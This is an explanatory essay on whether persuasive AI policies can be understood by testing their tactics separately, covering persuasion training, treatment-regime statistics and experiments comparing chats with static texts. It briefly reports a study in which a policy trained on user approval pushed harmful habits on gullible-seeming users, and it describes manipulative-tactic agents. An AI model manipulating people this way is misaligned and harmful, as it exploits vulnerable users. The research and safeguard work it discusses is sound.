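# Whether decomposed persuasion tactics capture what makes whole AI policies persuasive

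## What does it mean to break a persuasive AI policy into tactics?

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to change what people believe or do. The systems are mostly large language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text to write replies. The persuasion usually happens in a written chat about a political issue, a donation, a purchase or a health decision. Unlike a leaflet, a chat system can ask a question and choose its next message based on the answer.

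Researchers call the rule behind those choices a *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves through trial and reward. It is unrelated to government policy. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, write the rule as aₜ ∼ π(· | hₜ₋₁), where hₜ₋₁ is the conversation so far, π is the policy, and aₜ is the message the policy draws. The person's reply is then added to the history, and the policy draws another message. A developer can obtain a policy by training a model or by instructing an existing one to persuade. Either way, the policy covers every conversation that might happen, while a transcript records only one of them.

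A *tactic* is a named kind of persuasive move, such as citing evidence, telling a story or appealing to fear. Breaking a policy into tactics means describing its conversations as sequences of these moves and then testing the moves separately. The test often uses a *static message*, a text that does not change in response to its reader during the experiment. A message is still static even if an AI wrote it or fitted it to the reader's age or party beforehand. The policy itself produces an *adaptive dialogue*, in which each AI message depends on the person's earlier replies. How much of the policy's persuasiveness remains when its tactics are tested this way?

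### How an experiment measures persuasion

That power has a fairly standard measure. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), British adults rated their agreement with statements about a political issue from 0 to 100. They were then randomly assigned either to talk with a model that argued for a given stance or to join a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Afterwards, everyone rated the statements again. The *persuasive effect* is the average final rating in the group that talked with the model minus the average final rating in the control group, in percentage points (pp).

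Suppose, with invented numbers, that both groups start at 50, the people who met the AI finish at 60, and the control group finishes at 52. The effect is 8 pp rather than 10, because people drifted 2 points without any persuasion, perhaps from thinking about the issue while answering questions. We can measure that drift only with a control group. Adjusting for the initial ratings only makes the estimate more precise, since people start from very different places.

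An effect of 8 pp is an average shift, not the share of people who changed their minds. Everyone may have moved 8 points, or one person in ten may have moved 80 and the rest not at all. The effect also depends on what the control group did. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), the control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic, so the estimate excludes any effect of simply chatting with an AI. The same logic applies to behavioural outcomes, such as the share of people who donate.

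### From a policy to a list of tactics

Breaking a persuasive policy into tactics usually starts with a policy that persuades well. Practising on real people is slow and expensive, so developers often train the policy against simulated ones. In the work of Liu and colleagues, a second language model plays a person with a hidden profile, such as someone who defends a view tied to their identity or someone who resents any pressure. The persuading model sees only the conversation. After each reply, the training program asks the simulated person three yes-or-no questions outside the conversation, including whether they feel more open to the proposal than before, and reads the answers from the model's word probabilities. The program rewards the persuader for shifts towards "yes" and for conversations that end in acceptance, and penalises it for those that end in indecision or refusal.

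That persuader may use any approach that works. Zeng, Legaspi and Ikeda (2026) built a more constrained one in *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation*. On most turns, their policy picks from 27 named strategies, such as a logical appeal or praise for the user, and a retrieval program finds a sentence that carries out the choice. The list of tactics exists before training, and training adds the rule for choosing from it.

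The next step is to label the transcripts. Liu and colleagues tracked five moves: open questions about the person's concerns, evidence, details of a plan, requests for a commitment, and assurances that the choice belongs to the person. They charted how often each move appeared at each turn and summed up the trained policy as "diagnose-then-act", with questions early and concrete plans and requests later. Human annotators can do the labelling, or a language model can do it sentence by sentence, as in *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026). That study needed an extra category for greetings, chit-chat and other sentences that fitted no strategy, and in its charity scenario this category covered 52% of the sentences. The labelling scheme treats those sentences as unpersuasive, but this is an assumption that can be questioned.

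Counting labels does not show that the tactics work, as *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026), an audit of persuasive techniques in everyday chats, notes about its own labels. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model may switch tactics according to how receptive the person seems. If the model uses a tactic only on people who are already being persuaded, the tactic will look effective in the transcripts even if it does nothing. The last step is therefore to turn each label into a treatment that the experimenter can assign to participants at random, so that the policy no longer chooses who receives which tactic.

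A tactic can be tested with a fixed message or with an instruction to a live model. Hackenburg and colleagues in 2025 mostly used instructions. One told the model to concentrate on facts and evidence, another to tell stories, and a third to combine rhetorical elements that earlier researchers had collected from debates in the British parliament. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) varies the tactics within a conversation. At every turn, the program draws three manipulative tactics at random, and the model uses one of them or none. Experiments with fixed messages and experiments with instructions are both *component tests*, since they estimate the effect of one or more tactics instead of the effect of the whole policy. They test rather different things, though, because a model instructed to tell stories still reads each reply and picks a story to suit it, while a fixed message can't adapt.

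The route combines steps from these projects, none of which follows all of it. The five moves of Liu and colleagues describe a policy that has only talked to simulated people. Most of the strategies in the 2025 experiments came from the literature on persuasion, and the parliamentary ones came from human speakers.

### An invented exchange

Suppose a city plans to charge cars for entering its centre, and an AI is assigned to win support for the plan. Marta, a nurse, writes that she opposes it because it is one more tax. The AI asks how the charge would affect her in an ordinary week. She says she drives in for night shifts, from 8 pm to 4 am, when no buses run. The AI replies that the charge applies only from 7 am to 6 pm, so she would pay nothing. It adds that a similar charge elsewhere cut traffic by a fifth, that ambulances there now arrive sooner, and that revenue from this one would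 fund night buses.

Marta accepts this but worries about her sister, who sells flowers in the centre. The AI tells her about a stallholder in another city whose sales dipped for a month and then recovered. Marta says she would like to think it over. The AI agrees that the decision is hers and asks whether she could support a one-year trial.

| The AI's message | Label | Missing from the label |
|---|---|---|
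| Question about her week | Diagnostic question | It drew out the working hours that the next message relies on |
| Charging hours and three further facts | Evidence | It answered "one more tax" for her own case, with four checkable claims |
| The stallholder's sales | Story | It met the worry about her sister, with one checkable claim |
| Her decision; a one-year trial? | Autonomy, commitment request | It came once her objections had run out, and asked for less because she hesitated |

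If the second message were made static and sent to a man who drives to work at eight in the morning, he would learn from the same charging hours that he will pay every day. The hours would then be evidence against the charge, although they were evidence in its favour for Marta, and the label "evidence" fits both cases equally well. The opening question would fare even worse, because in print it can prompt some reflection, but the AI wouldn't get the answer it needed.

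A tally of tactics also doesn't record how many facts a message contains. One entry under "evidence" would look the same whether the second message held one fact or twenty. Researchers measure this by counting the fact-checkable claims in a conversation, called *claim density* here. This conversation contains five.

A cruder policy could send everyone a question, some evidence, a story and a request, in that order, whatever they write back. Its transcripts would have the same labels as those in the table, so the labels alone would not distinguish it from the earlier policy, which adapts to replies. Finer labels would help, such as "answers the stated objection" or "asks for less after hesitation". But these describe how a message relates to what came before it rather than what kind of message it is, and a fixed text cannot adapt to what came before.

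### Why take a policy apart, and why hesitate

Researchers still have good reasons to decompose policies, most plainly to explain why they persuade. A test of the whole policy yields one number. Liu and colleagues point out that, in training, a final yes or no does not show whether success came from skilful diagnosis of the person's concerns or from something random. Someone judging whether a system is dangerous will want to know whether it won people over with true facts or by frightening them, which the overall effect does not show.

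Breaking persuasion into tactics also gives developers of safeguards specific targets. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) identified six mechanisms, including trust and rapport, deception, and changes to how a choice is presented. They linked each mechanism to features of a model so that developers could target it with classifiers, monitoring or better instructions. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes an interface that exposes manipulative tactics to users, tested with a manipulating agent that draws on a list of 17. The agent planned its tactic before writing each message, so the researchers did not have to infer tactics from the text alone, which they had tried and found unreliable. A safeguard of this kind therefore needs a reliable way to detect tactics as well as a list of them.

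Findings about tactics may also stay useful longer than findings about whole policies. Developers replace their systems every few months, and a result about one policy can stop being relevant when that policy is replaced. In *Enhancing Persuasive Dialogue Agents by Synthesizing Cross-Disciplinary Communication Strategies*, Nozue, Nakano and colleagues (2026) expanded the ten strategies of Persuasion for Good, a widely used collection of conversations about giving to charity, to 31. They call the set "method-independent", meaning that systems built in quite different ways could use it. That is true of the list, but a tactic's *effect* may still change when another system uses it, and findings about tactics will last only if the effect carries over.

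Testing fixed messages also makes it easier to protect participants, because an ethics committee can read a fixed message in full, whereas nobody can read in advance everything that a live manipulative policy might write to them. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), for example, rules out inducing real harm in an experiment and keeps the stakes low.

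One objection to breaking a policy into tactics is that its influence may lie in how it responds to the user, rather than in any tactic that could be listed. El-Sayed and colleagues raise this objection themselves, arguing that back-and-forth exchange lets a system adjust its strategy to the user in real time, and that a long interaction lets it advance in steps too small to notice. So they recommend testing overall persuasive ability on people as well as the individual components. Akbulut and colleagues call manipulation "fundamentally a dyadic phenomenon", meaning that it happens between two parties. Adding more tactics to the list would not answer the objection, because the list would still leave out how the policy chooses among them.

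The worry is entirely right for the simulated people of Liu and colleagues, because a tactic's effect on them depends on who they are and when it is used. A character with an entrenched belief needs evidence, while one who resents pressure needs a free choice, however good the arguments are. If a persuader repeats a strategy more than twice without progress, the character is supposed to become permanently resistant to it. The designers drew on psychological research, but they wrote these rules into the simulation, so it cannot show that real people behave this way.

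In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on approval from simulated users. The resulting policy encouraged harmful habits in users whose background suggested they were gullible, while treating the others properly. Encouragement is an ordinary tactic, and the damage came from the policy's choice of whom to encourage.

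A defender of decomposition can answer that responsiveness may be mostly a way of delivering content. If a leaflet listing the charging hours would also have persuaded Marta, the AI's question did little more than save her some reading, and a long enough static text could hold an answer for every sort of driver. But if she was persuaded because somebody seemed to have listened, no leaflet would have the same effect, and the fair test is to run the whole policy on people. These accounts predict different results, so experiments can help decide between them, provided it is clear under what conditions the effects of separate tactics should add up to the effect of the whole policy.

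## When do the effects of the parts add up to the effect of the whole?

A persuasive policy draws on *ingredients*, which include tactics such as citing evidence and moves such as asking a diagnostic question. For any set S of ingredients, let v(S) be the persuasive effect, in percentage points, when the policy has those ingredients available and no others. With nothing available the effect is zero, so v(∅) = 0. The effects are *additive* if, for every set S,

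v(S) = Σ v({i}), summing over each ingredient i in S.

The effects of the parts add up to the effect of the whole when each part contributes as much as it would alone, whatever else is available. If facts alone move people by 4 percentage points and a story alone moves them by 3, a policy with both must then move them by 7.

A policy with both facts and a story available may show a given person only one of them, so v(S) depends on the rule for using the ingredients as well as on the ingredients themselves.

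An *interaction effect* is the amount by which one ingredient's effect changes when another is present. For two ingredients i and j, it is

m({i, j}) = v({i, j}) − v({i}) − v({j}).

If facts and a story together move people by only 5 pp instead of 7, the interaction is −2, perhaps because they partly make the same point. Larger sets can have interactions of their own that no smaller set reveals. Jansma (2026), in *Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling*, gives the general formula:

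m(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(T), summing over every subset T of S,

where |S| is the number of ingredients in S. What remains, after subtracting everything that smaller sets explain, is the interaction of the whole set. The effects are additive exactly when every interaction of two or more ingredients is zero. Checking this completely means measuring v for all 2ⁿ sets of n ingredients. Three ingredients give 8 sets, while the 27 strategies in the system of Zeng and colleagues would give more than 134 million.

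Jansma's example comes from a climate model with 14 influences on temperature, such as carbon dioxide and methane. The outcome was warming beyond 2°C, added up over the years to 2100. With all 14 influences switched on, it came to 141.30 degree-years, but the effects of switching them on one at a time summed to 108.85, or 23% less. An influence that warms the planet by half a degree adds nothing to this outcome by itself, but it adds a good deal once carbon dioxide has pushed the temperature past 2°C.

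Persuasion can have thresholds too. Suppose someone donates only after hearing two good reasons. Neither reason would produce a donation when tested alone, but the two together would. The effects of the same two reasons might add up exactly on a 0–100 attitude scale, so whether effects are additive can depend on what the experimenter measures.

### The gain from adapting

Medical statisticians have long worked on a similar problem, because doctors also choose each step based on how the patient responded to the last one. In *Optimal dynamic treatment regimes*, Murphy (2003) defines a *dynamic treatment regime* as a list of decision rules, one for each period, that fit the treatment to a person's changing status. In one programme to prevent behavioural problems in children, a counsellor scored each family's functioning every semester. Families scoring 8 or less had the greatest need and received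 16 home visits the next semester, those scoring 9 to 16 received 8, and the rest received 4. Murphy notes that researchers call such regimes "tailored communications" when the treatment is health information. A chat policy also fits the definition, with messages as the treatments and the person's replies as the changing status.

A static regime sets every step in advance. *Estimating the Comparative Effectiveness of Feeding Interventions*, a paper on children in intensive care, contrasts "feed from day 3" with a rule to feed a child on each day without mechanical ventilation. The first is static because following it requires only counting days.

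Much of the theory comes from James Robins, a physician who turned to statistics. Richardson and Rotnitzky (2014), in *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins*, trace his interest partly to his experience of adjusting treatments as patients' conditions changed. Their simplest case has two treatments, with a measurement in between. For persuasion, let a₁ be the first message, L the person's reply, a₂ the second message, and Y(a₁, a₂) the change in attitude that the person would show after those two messages. The best fixed sequence achieves

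V_fixed = max over a₁ and a₂ of E[Y(a₁, a₂)],

where E denotes the average over people. The best adaptive policy achieves

V_adaptive = max over a₁ of E[ max over a₂ of E[Y(a₁, a₂) | L] ].

*An experimental design for the development of adaptive treatment strategies* (Murphy, 2005) gives a more general version of the second formula. The first and second formulas differ in where the second "max" appears. A fixed sequence uses the same second message for everybody, while an adaptive policy chooses the second message after each reply. With two possible messages at each step, there are four fixed sequences. If there are also two possible replies, there are eight adaptive rules, including the four fixed sequences, which ignore the reply.

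The *gain from adapting* is V_adaptive − V_fixed. It can't be negative, because the best adaptive policy is chosen from a set that includes policies that ignore what people say. Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, but this doesn't change the comparison. *Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes and Partial Welfare Ordering* (2019) proves that the best rule without randomness does as well as the best rule with it.

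An actual policy may be far from the best one, though. If it adapts to wrong inferences about its users, it can be less persuasive than a good leaflet, which makes its gain from adapting negative.

The position of the second "max" also explains why testing opening moves separately can mislead. Murphy (2005) points out that the best first treatment when a standard treatment follows need not be the best first treatment in an adaptive strategy. One reason, called "diagnostic effects" in slides from a 2007 ISCTM congress on clinical trials, is that a treatment may help fewer patients at first but bring out symptoms that show what to try next.

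In the extreme case, the first step only provides information. *Efficient estimation of optimal regimes under a no direct effect assumption* (Liu, Shahn and colleagues, 2019) studies medical tests of this kind. It defines the *value of information* as the expected outcome of the best regime that can use the test, minus that of the best regime that cannot. One trial it discusses followed people with HIV in Uganda and Zimbabwe. Caregivers saw a count of immune cells every 12 weeks for some patients but not for others. Counting cells has no biological effect, yet the death rate was 1.35 times as high among patients whose caregivers lacked the counts (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 1.65). A component test of the count alone, with no change in treatment afterwards, would have shown no benefit.

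### A worked example

Suppose an AI can send one persuasive message, which either presents facts or tells a story. For half of its users, facts shift attitudes 10 percentage points toward the AI's position, while a story shifts them 2 points away, perhaps because these users feel manipulated. The effects are reversed for the other half. The AI can also start by asking a diagnostic question. The answer always reveals which group the user is in, but answering doesn't change anyone's attitude. The AI always sends a message if one is available.

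| Ingredients available | What the policy does | v(S), in pp |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 0 |
| Question | Asks, then has nothing to send | 0 |
| Facts | Sends everyone the facts | 4 |
| Story | Sends everyone the story | 4 |
| Question and facts | Asks, then sends everyone the facts | 4 |
| Question and story | Asks, then sends everyone the story | 4 |
| Facts and story | Guesses which message to send | 4 |
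| All three | Asks, then sends the matching message | 10 |

Each 4 is the average of 10 and −2. Since no fixed choice of message does better than 4, the gain from adapting is 6.

How much does each ingredient contribute to the 10? There are at least four reasonable ways to calculate it.

Tested alone, the question has an effect of 0 and each of the two messages has an effect of 4, for a total of 8. Removing any one ingredient from the full policy lowers the effect from 10 to 4, a loss of 6. The three losses total 18, nearly twice the effect of the whole policy, because 6 of the 10 points need all three ingredients. Those points disappear whichever ingredient is removed, so the sum counts them three times.

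A factorial experiment switches the ingredients on and off in every combination. An ingredient's *main effect* is the difference it makes, averaged over all combinations of the others. The question adds 6 when both messages, the facts and the story, are available and nothing otherwise, so its main effect is (0 + 0 + 0 + 6)/4 = 1.5. By the same calculation, each message has a main effect of 3.5.

The last method comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it for dividing a group's earnings among its members. An ingredient's *Shapley value* is the average amount it adds when the ingredients are added one at a time, taken over all possible orders. The question adds 6 when it comes last, which happens in a third of the orders, and nothing otherwise, so its value is 2. The facts add 4, 6, 4, 4, 6 and 0 in the six possible orders, which average 4. The story's value is also 4.

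| | Tested alone | Lost when removed | Factorial main effect | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 0 | 6 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Facts | 4 | 6 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Story | 4 | 6 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Sum | 8 | 18 | 8.5 | 10 |

The Shapley values always sum to the whole effect. Jansma shows that they divide each interaction equally among the ingredients that take part in it. The interactions here are −4 between facts and story, since having both is no better than having one if the AI must guess, and +6 among all three ingredients. The question's share is therefore 6/3 = 2, and the facts' share is 4 − 4/2 + 6/3 = 4.

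The columns are all correct, but they serve different purposes. A campaigner who wants to copy a message into a leaflet needs the effect of an ingredient alone. A developer deciding which capability to block needs the removal losses. Blocking the question would cut the effect by 6, even though the question has no effect by itself. The losses can't be added together, however, because blocking both the question and the facts would still cut the effect by only 6.

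An ingredient's main effect is its average effect across settings in which each of the other ingredients is present half the time. This average is useful for screening a long list, but it may not describe any policy that someone would build. A Shapley value divides the credit for the total effect and doesn't predict the result of any particular change. In this example, the question has a Shapley value of 2, but adding it raises the effect by either 0 or 6.

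*Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026), a paper on explaining the predictions of machine-learning models, gives a formula that relates the four columns. Suppose each of the other ingredients is independently present with probability p. The question adds 6 only if both messages are present, which has probability p², so it adds 6p² on average. Setting p = 0 gives its effect alone, 0, and setting p = 1 gives the removal loss, 6. Setting p = ½ gives the main effect, 1.5, and averaging over all values of p from 0 to 1 gives the Shapley value, 2. If effects were additive, p would make no difference and the four columns would be identical.

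### When the total matches by luck

The effects of the single ingredients add up to 8, which is close to the whole policy's effect of 10 only because the interactions of −4 and +6 nearly cancel out. A researcher who tested only single ingredients might wrongly conclude that they capture four-fifths of the policy's effect.

The two totals can match exactly even when the parts depend on each other. Suppose the wrong message had no effect instead of lowering support by 2. Each message alone would then average 5, and the single effects would sum to 10, the effect of the whole policy. Yet without its question, the policy would still achieve only 5. If the wrong message raised support by 6, the single effects would sum to 16, compared with the policy's 10. Agreement between the two totals is therefore weak evidence that the parts work independently.

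Testing the tactics in pairs wouldn't solve the problem. The question helps only when both the facts and the story are available to choose between, so pairing it with just one of them would show no interaction.

The example also depends on a limit of one message per person. If the AI could send both messages to everyone, and each person's reactions added up, everyone would move by 10 − 2 = 8, and the gain from adapting would shrink from 6 to 2. If the wrong message also did no harm and people read to the end, a text containing both messages would do as well as the adaptive policy, so responsiveness would only be a way of delivering content.

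Two changes make the example more realistic. First, the AI may misread some users' answers. If it misreads a share e of them, its average effect is 10 − 12e, because each mistake replaces +10 with −2. Misreading one person in four reduces the effect to 7, and misreading more than half makes the policy worse than a fixed message. Second, questions may irritate people. A question that lowers everyone's support by 3 would look harmful when tested alone, but it would still belong in the best policy, because the effect would be 7 with the question and 4 without it.

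In this example, the loss from removing the question equals the gain from adapting, because the AI has no other way to learn about its users. In real conversations, people often reveal information without being asked. Marta, the nurse in the invented exchange, called the traffic charge "one more tax" before the AI asked her anything, so it could still have adapted somewhat without its question. Facts known beforehand can also help. If the AI could use age or party to guess the right message for three people in four, it would reach 7 points without asking a question. Profile-based targeting would then account for 3 points of the 6-point gain, and a conversation could add only the other 3.

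### Rebuilding the policy from separate tests

Separate tests could have predicted the 10 if they had recorded who was who. Suppose the researcher asks everyone the diagnostic question, sends facts or a story at random, and reports the results separately for each answer. The averages of 4 would split into +10 and −2, and anyone could see which message to send to whom. For a policy d that sends message d(l) after reply l, the calculation is

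V(d) = Σ P(l | a₁) · E[Y | a₁, l, d(l)], summing over every possible reply l.

P(l | a₁) is the probability of reply l to the opening message. In the example, the sum is ½ × 10 + ½ × 10 = 10. The sum is a simple version of Robins's G-computation formula, which Murphy presents in the 2003 paper along with its assumptions. It assumes that nothing unmeasured influences both the choice of message and the outcome, which random assignment at each step ensures. It also assumes that the data contain the messages the policy would send after each kind of reply.

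That last requirement is hard to meet with language models, which rarely write the same message twice. A researcher has to group messages into categories such as "facts that answer the stated objection", and the accuracy of the calculation then depends on the categories. If a policy succeeds by picking the one fact that matters to Marta, an average over all factual replies to nurses won't reproduce its effect.

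Completely separate experiments, with different people at each step, require more assumptions. Murphy's 2005 paper describes which assumptions would let researchers find the best adaptive strategy from one experiment per decision as an open problem. It gives a favourable case from medical decision-making, in which the early steps only reveal information and the past affects later outcomes only through the patient's current state. The invented question fits this case, but a real one may not, because asking Marta about her shifts could make her more willing to listen to whatever comes next.

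### What a static component test can miss

The first possible source of error is that tactics can interact when combined, which a list of their separate effects doesn't capture. Two tactics may make the same point, or one may build on the other. The measuring scale can also create interactions, since someone who already rates a proposal at 95 out of 100 can raise that rating by only 5 points, however many good arguments follow.

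The order of the parts can also matter, but v(S) leaves it out because a set has no order. An early step may prepare people for a later one. In an example in Murphy's 2005 paper, people treated for alcohol dependence learn during therapy how to use counselling, so later counselling helps them more than it helps people who started on medication.

Murphy also describes a less obvious effect of an early step, which is to change who still needs persuading or treating. In this hypothetical case, half the patients lead structured lives and half lead chaotic ones, and nobody has recorded which. Among those who do not respond to their first treatment, structured patients do better with intensified treatment (abstinent on 30% of days, against 20% after a switch), while chaotic patients do better with a switch (15%, against 10% with intensified treatment). These figures are the same whichever treatment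 came first.

Medication fails for 30% of both structured and chaotic patients, so those who need a second step are an even mix. For them, intensifying works better on average than switching, by 20% to 17.5%. Therapy fails for only 10% of structured patients but 50% of chaotic ones, so most of those who need a second step are chaotic. Switching then works better, by 15.8% to 13.3%. The best second step therefore depends on the first, even though the first doesn't change how any individual would respond to the second. An opening argument may sort listeners in the same way. People who still disagree after a strong factual case are not a random sample, so a story that works on people who haven't heard that case could fail with them.

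The third thing that decomposition may lose is how the policy responds to the person. The *Primer for clinical researchers on innovative trial designs for emergency medicine* notes that doctors may know how well each treatment works alone without knowing how well the regime works. It adds that assigning patients to different fixed sequences compares the sequences, not the regimes. A persuasion test that uses a fixed sequence of tactics has the same limit, even if every tactic is in the right order.

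Adapting messages to people helps only when the best message differs between them and something they say helps to predict which one it is. If facts move some people by 10 and others by 3, but a story moves nobody by more than 2, the policy should send facts to everyone, even though people react differently. *A "SMART" Design for Building Individualized Treatment Sequences* (Lei, Nahum-Shani and colleagues, 2012) describes an example from a study of children with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. Among children who did not respond to a low dose of medication or behavioural treatment, those who had followed it poorly did better when clinicians added the other kind of treatment than when they intensified the first. How well a child had followed the first treatment was therefore useful in choosing what to do next.

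Finally, a static message may contain less content than a conversation. Suppose every factual claim adds 0.5 pp. A short text with 4 claims would move people by 2 pp and a conversation with 20 would move them by 10 pp, even if the AI ignored their replies. An experimenter who compared the two might attribute the 8-point difference to dialogue when the extra claims caused it. Adding content to the static text can also backfire. The ISCTM slides warn that an excessive treatment burden leads patients to stop following the treatment, and a static text that matches a conversation claim for claim may similarly lose readers before it reaches the claim that would have persuaded them.

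None of these losses matters if four conditions all hold. Each ingredient must add the same amount on the chosen scale, whatever else the person has encountered. That amount must not depend on where the ingredient comes in the conversation. The person's replies must not change which message would work best. The static texts must also deliver as much content as the policy does, to people who take it in equally well. A policy that gives everyone the same few unrelated facts, each with a fixed effect, would meet all four conditions. If it always used the same ingredients in the same order, one static text could reproduce the whole sequence, so the first two conditions would be needed only to divide the total effect among the tactics, not to predict it.

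## How much of the effect is lost when a conversation becomes a static message?

Several research groups have let some people talk with a persuasive AI while others read a text, and then compared how far each group moved. A convenient summary is the share of the effect that the text keeps:

share kept = (effect of the static text) ÷ (effect of the conversation),

where both effects are differences from a control group. A share of 70% means that 30% of the effect is lost. Across the studies below, the share runs from about 13% to 100% or more. Much of that spread seems to come from the texts, which range from a bare list of facts to a reply written for one reader.

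### Conversation against a short argument

In two of the three experiments that Hackenburg and colleagues reported in 2025, some people read a 200-word persuasive message instead of chatting. GPT-4o wrote the messages in one experiment and GPT-4.5 in the other. Conversation moved people further than the message by 2.94 pp (41%) with GPT-4o and 3.60 pp (52%) with GPT-4.5.

Those percentages are relative to the message's effect, so they are larger than the share lost. If 2.94 pp is 41% of the message's effect, the message moved people by about 7.2 pp and the conversation by about 10.1 pp. Replacing the conversation with the message therefore lost about 29% of the effect. With GPT-4.5, the figures are 6.9 and 10.5 pp, a loss of 34%.

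GPT-4.5 had written its static messages without any extra training in persuasion, so the researchers left out the GPT-4.5 conversations in which a second program had picked the most persuasive of several draft replies. They didn't equalise exposure, though. Participants could stop after two turns without losing their fee, yet the average conversation lasted 7 turns and 9 minutes, while most adults can read 200 words in about a minute.

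The extra facts that fit into a nine-minute conversation probably explain only part of the gap. Across the prompts that Hackenburg and colleagues compared, each additional fact-checkable claim in a conversation was associated with 0.30 pp more persuasion. At that rate, it would take about 10 extra claims to produce the gap for GPT-4o and 12 for GPT-4.5, but the average conversation across all the experiments contained only 5.6 claims. Extra facts could explain the whole gap only if these two models made far more claims than average, which is possible, since a later version of GPT-4o made more than 25 per conversation when told to concentrate on facts. The rate is also rough, because the prompts differed in more than the number of claims they produced.

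### Stopping after one tailored message

*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) came closer to isolating the back-and-forth. In its second study, 903 American adults each named a conspiracy theory they believed and explained what had convinced them. GPT-5.2 then argued against the belief, in a three-round dialogue with 336 of them and in a single message to 364 others. The remaining 203, the control group, chatted with it about firefighters, the medical system, or cats and dogs. The model's instructions for the single message matched those for the dialogue, except for one added sentence telling it not to end with a question.

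Belief, on a scale from 0 to 100, fell by 14.6 points after the dialogue, 11.8 after the single message and 1.4 in the control group. After adjusting for initial belief, the researchers estimated effects of 13.1 points for the dialogue and 10.3 for the message. The message's effect was therefore about 79% as large as the dialogue's, with a 95% interval from 58% to 101%. Among participants who started above the midpoint of the scale, 23% ended below it after the dialogue, 17% after the message and 1.5% in the control group.

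More people dropped out of the dialogue (5.1%) than the message (0.8%), which could bias the comparison if the dialogue was failing to persuade those who left. When Costello and colleagues counted everyone who dropped out as unmoved, the effects became 12.5 points for the dialogue and 10.3 for the message, so the message kept 82% of the dialogue's effect.

The AI wrote this single message in reply to a belief, and the reasons for it, that each participant had already written down. In the invented exchange, Marta, the nurse, would have written that the traffic charge was one more tax and received one long answer to that complaint, with no chance to mention her sister's flower stall. The study thus removed the later rounds of adaptation but kept the first. In the notation of the previous section, the model still saw a reply L before choosing its message. A text written in advance for everyone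 would lose that first round too, and the 79% doesn't measure how much that would reduce the effect.

The dialogue also contained more factual claims, averaging 44.1 against 19.0 in the message. The message thus kept about four-fifths of the effect with 43% of the claims. If claims accounted for the whole effect, those in the message added about 0.54 points each and the 25 extra ones in the dialogue only about 0.11. Perhaps the model leads with its best evidence and later claims add little, or perhaps the number of claims is a poor guide to what persuades people. The paper's first study gives some support to the second explanation, because halving the length of the AI's replies did not detectably weaken the dialogue. The gap of 2.8 points could still come from the extra claims, the chance to answer new objections, or both.

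### Conversation against a list of facts

Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) found a much larger loss in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*. They ran one experiment in the days after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, and another after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. They analysed 472 and 1,042 people, respectively, who held a conspiratorial view of the event. Half talked for at least five rounds with a version of Google's Gemini, which tried to talk them out of their view. A quarter read 15 fact-checked points about the event, with citations from news organisations, and the last quarter argued with the AI about cats and dogs.

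Compared with the control group, the conversation lowered belief in the theory that people had described by 6.95 points in the Trump study and 7.48 in the Kirk study. It lowered belief by 5.60 points more than the list did in the Trump study (95% interval 1.48 to 9.72) and 6.48 points more in the Kirk study (3.43 to 9.52). By subtraction, the list lowered belief by about 1.4 and 1.0 points, or 19% and 13% of the conversation's effect.

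Dropout makes the Trump result less certain, because 32 people quit the conversation and none quit the list. The main analysis assumed that the dropouts' views had not changed. The researchers also ran a worst-case calculation, which discards the most extreme answers from the group with fewer dropouts. In that calculation, the interval for the difference between conversation and list includes zero in the Trump study but not in the Kirk study.

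The list differed from the conversation in almost every way that could affect persuasion. It was not tailored to the reader's beliefs, and it presented information without arguing for a conclusion. The AI had similar facts, plus rumours that investigators had already debunked and an instruction to persuade "very effectively". It could also appeal to caution where nobody yet knew the truth, and often did so in the Trump study. The conversations lasted 6.9 minutes on average.

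Results for the other questions suggest that tailoring was part of the difference. In the Trump study, the list kept about 19% of the conversation's effect on the theory people had put in their own words, but 40% on whether there were "hidden or undisclosed factors" and 54% on whether there was a cover-up. In the Kirk study the shares were 13%, 18% and 21%. These shares come from subtracting noisy estimates, and only 96 of the believers in the Trump study read the list, so the exact values mean little. Still, in both studies the list did worst on the theory people had described themselves, which is where a general list should do worst.

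### When the text does just as well

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports two other experiments, with 1,862 and 1,819 people, that found no clear gain from a six-turn conversation over a single message. The experiments had enough participants to detect a difference of about 2 percentage points.

Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, instead tried to move Americans towards the middle of a seven-point scale on whether to reduce immigration. A GPT-4o chatbot talked with 287 people, another 283 talked with a human participant who could earn a dollar by changing their mind, and 277 read a text. The text repeated, word for word, a list of arguments that the chatbot and the human persuaders could also use. No two of the three groups differed significantly in how far from the middle they ended up, though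 the text group moved the most on average.

Walter's experiment tests interaction better than a comparison with a bare fact list does, because the chatbot and the text had the same arguments. But it can't show what share of the effect the static text kept, because the immigration experiment had no control group. Walter also excluded everyone who began at the midpoint, and since people rarely give exactly the same answer twice, some movement towards it would probably have happened anyway. That drift should be similar in all three groups, so it shouldn't bias the comparison between them. The group sizes are a more serious limit, because groups of fewer than 300 could easily miss a gap of 3 points on a 100-point scale, which is less than a fifth of a step on a seven-point scale.

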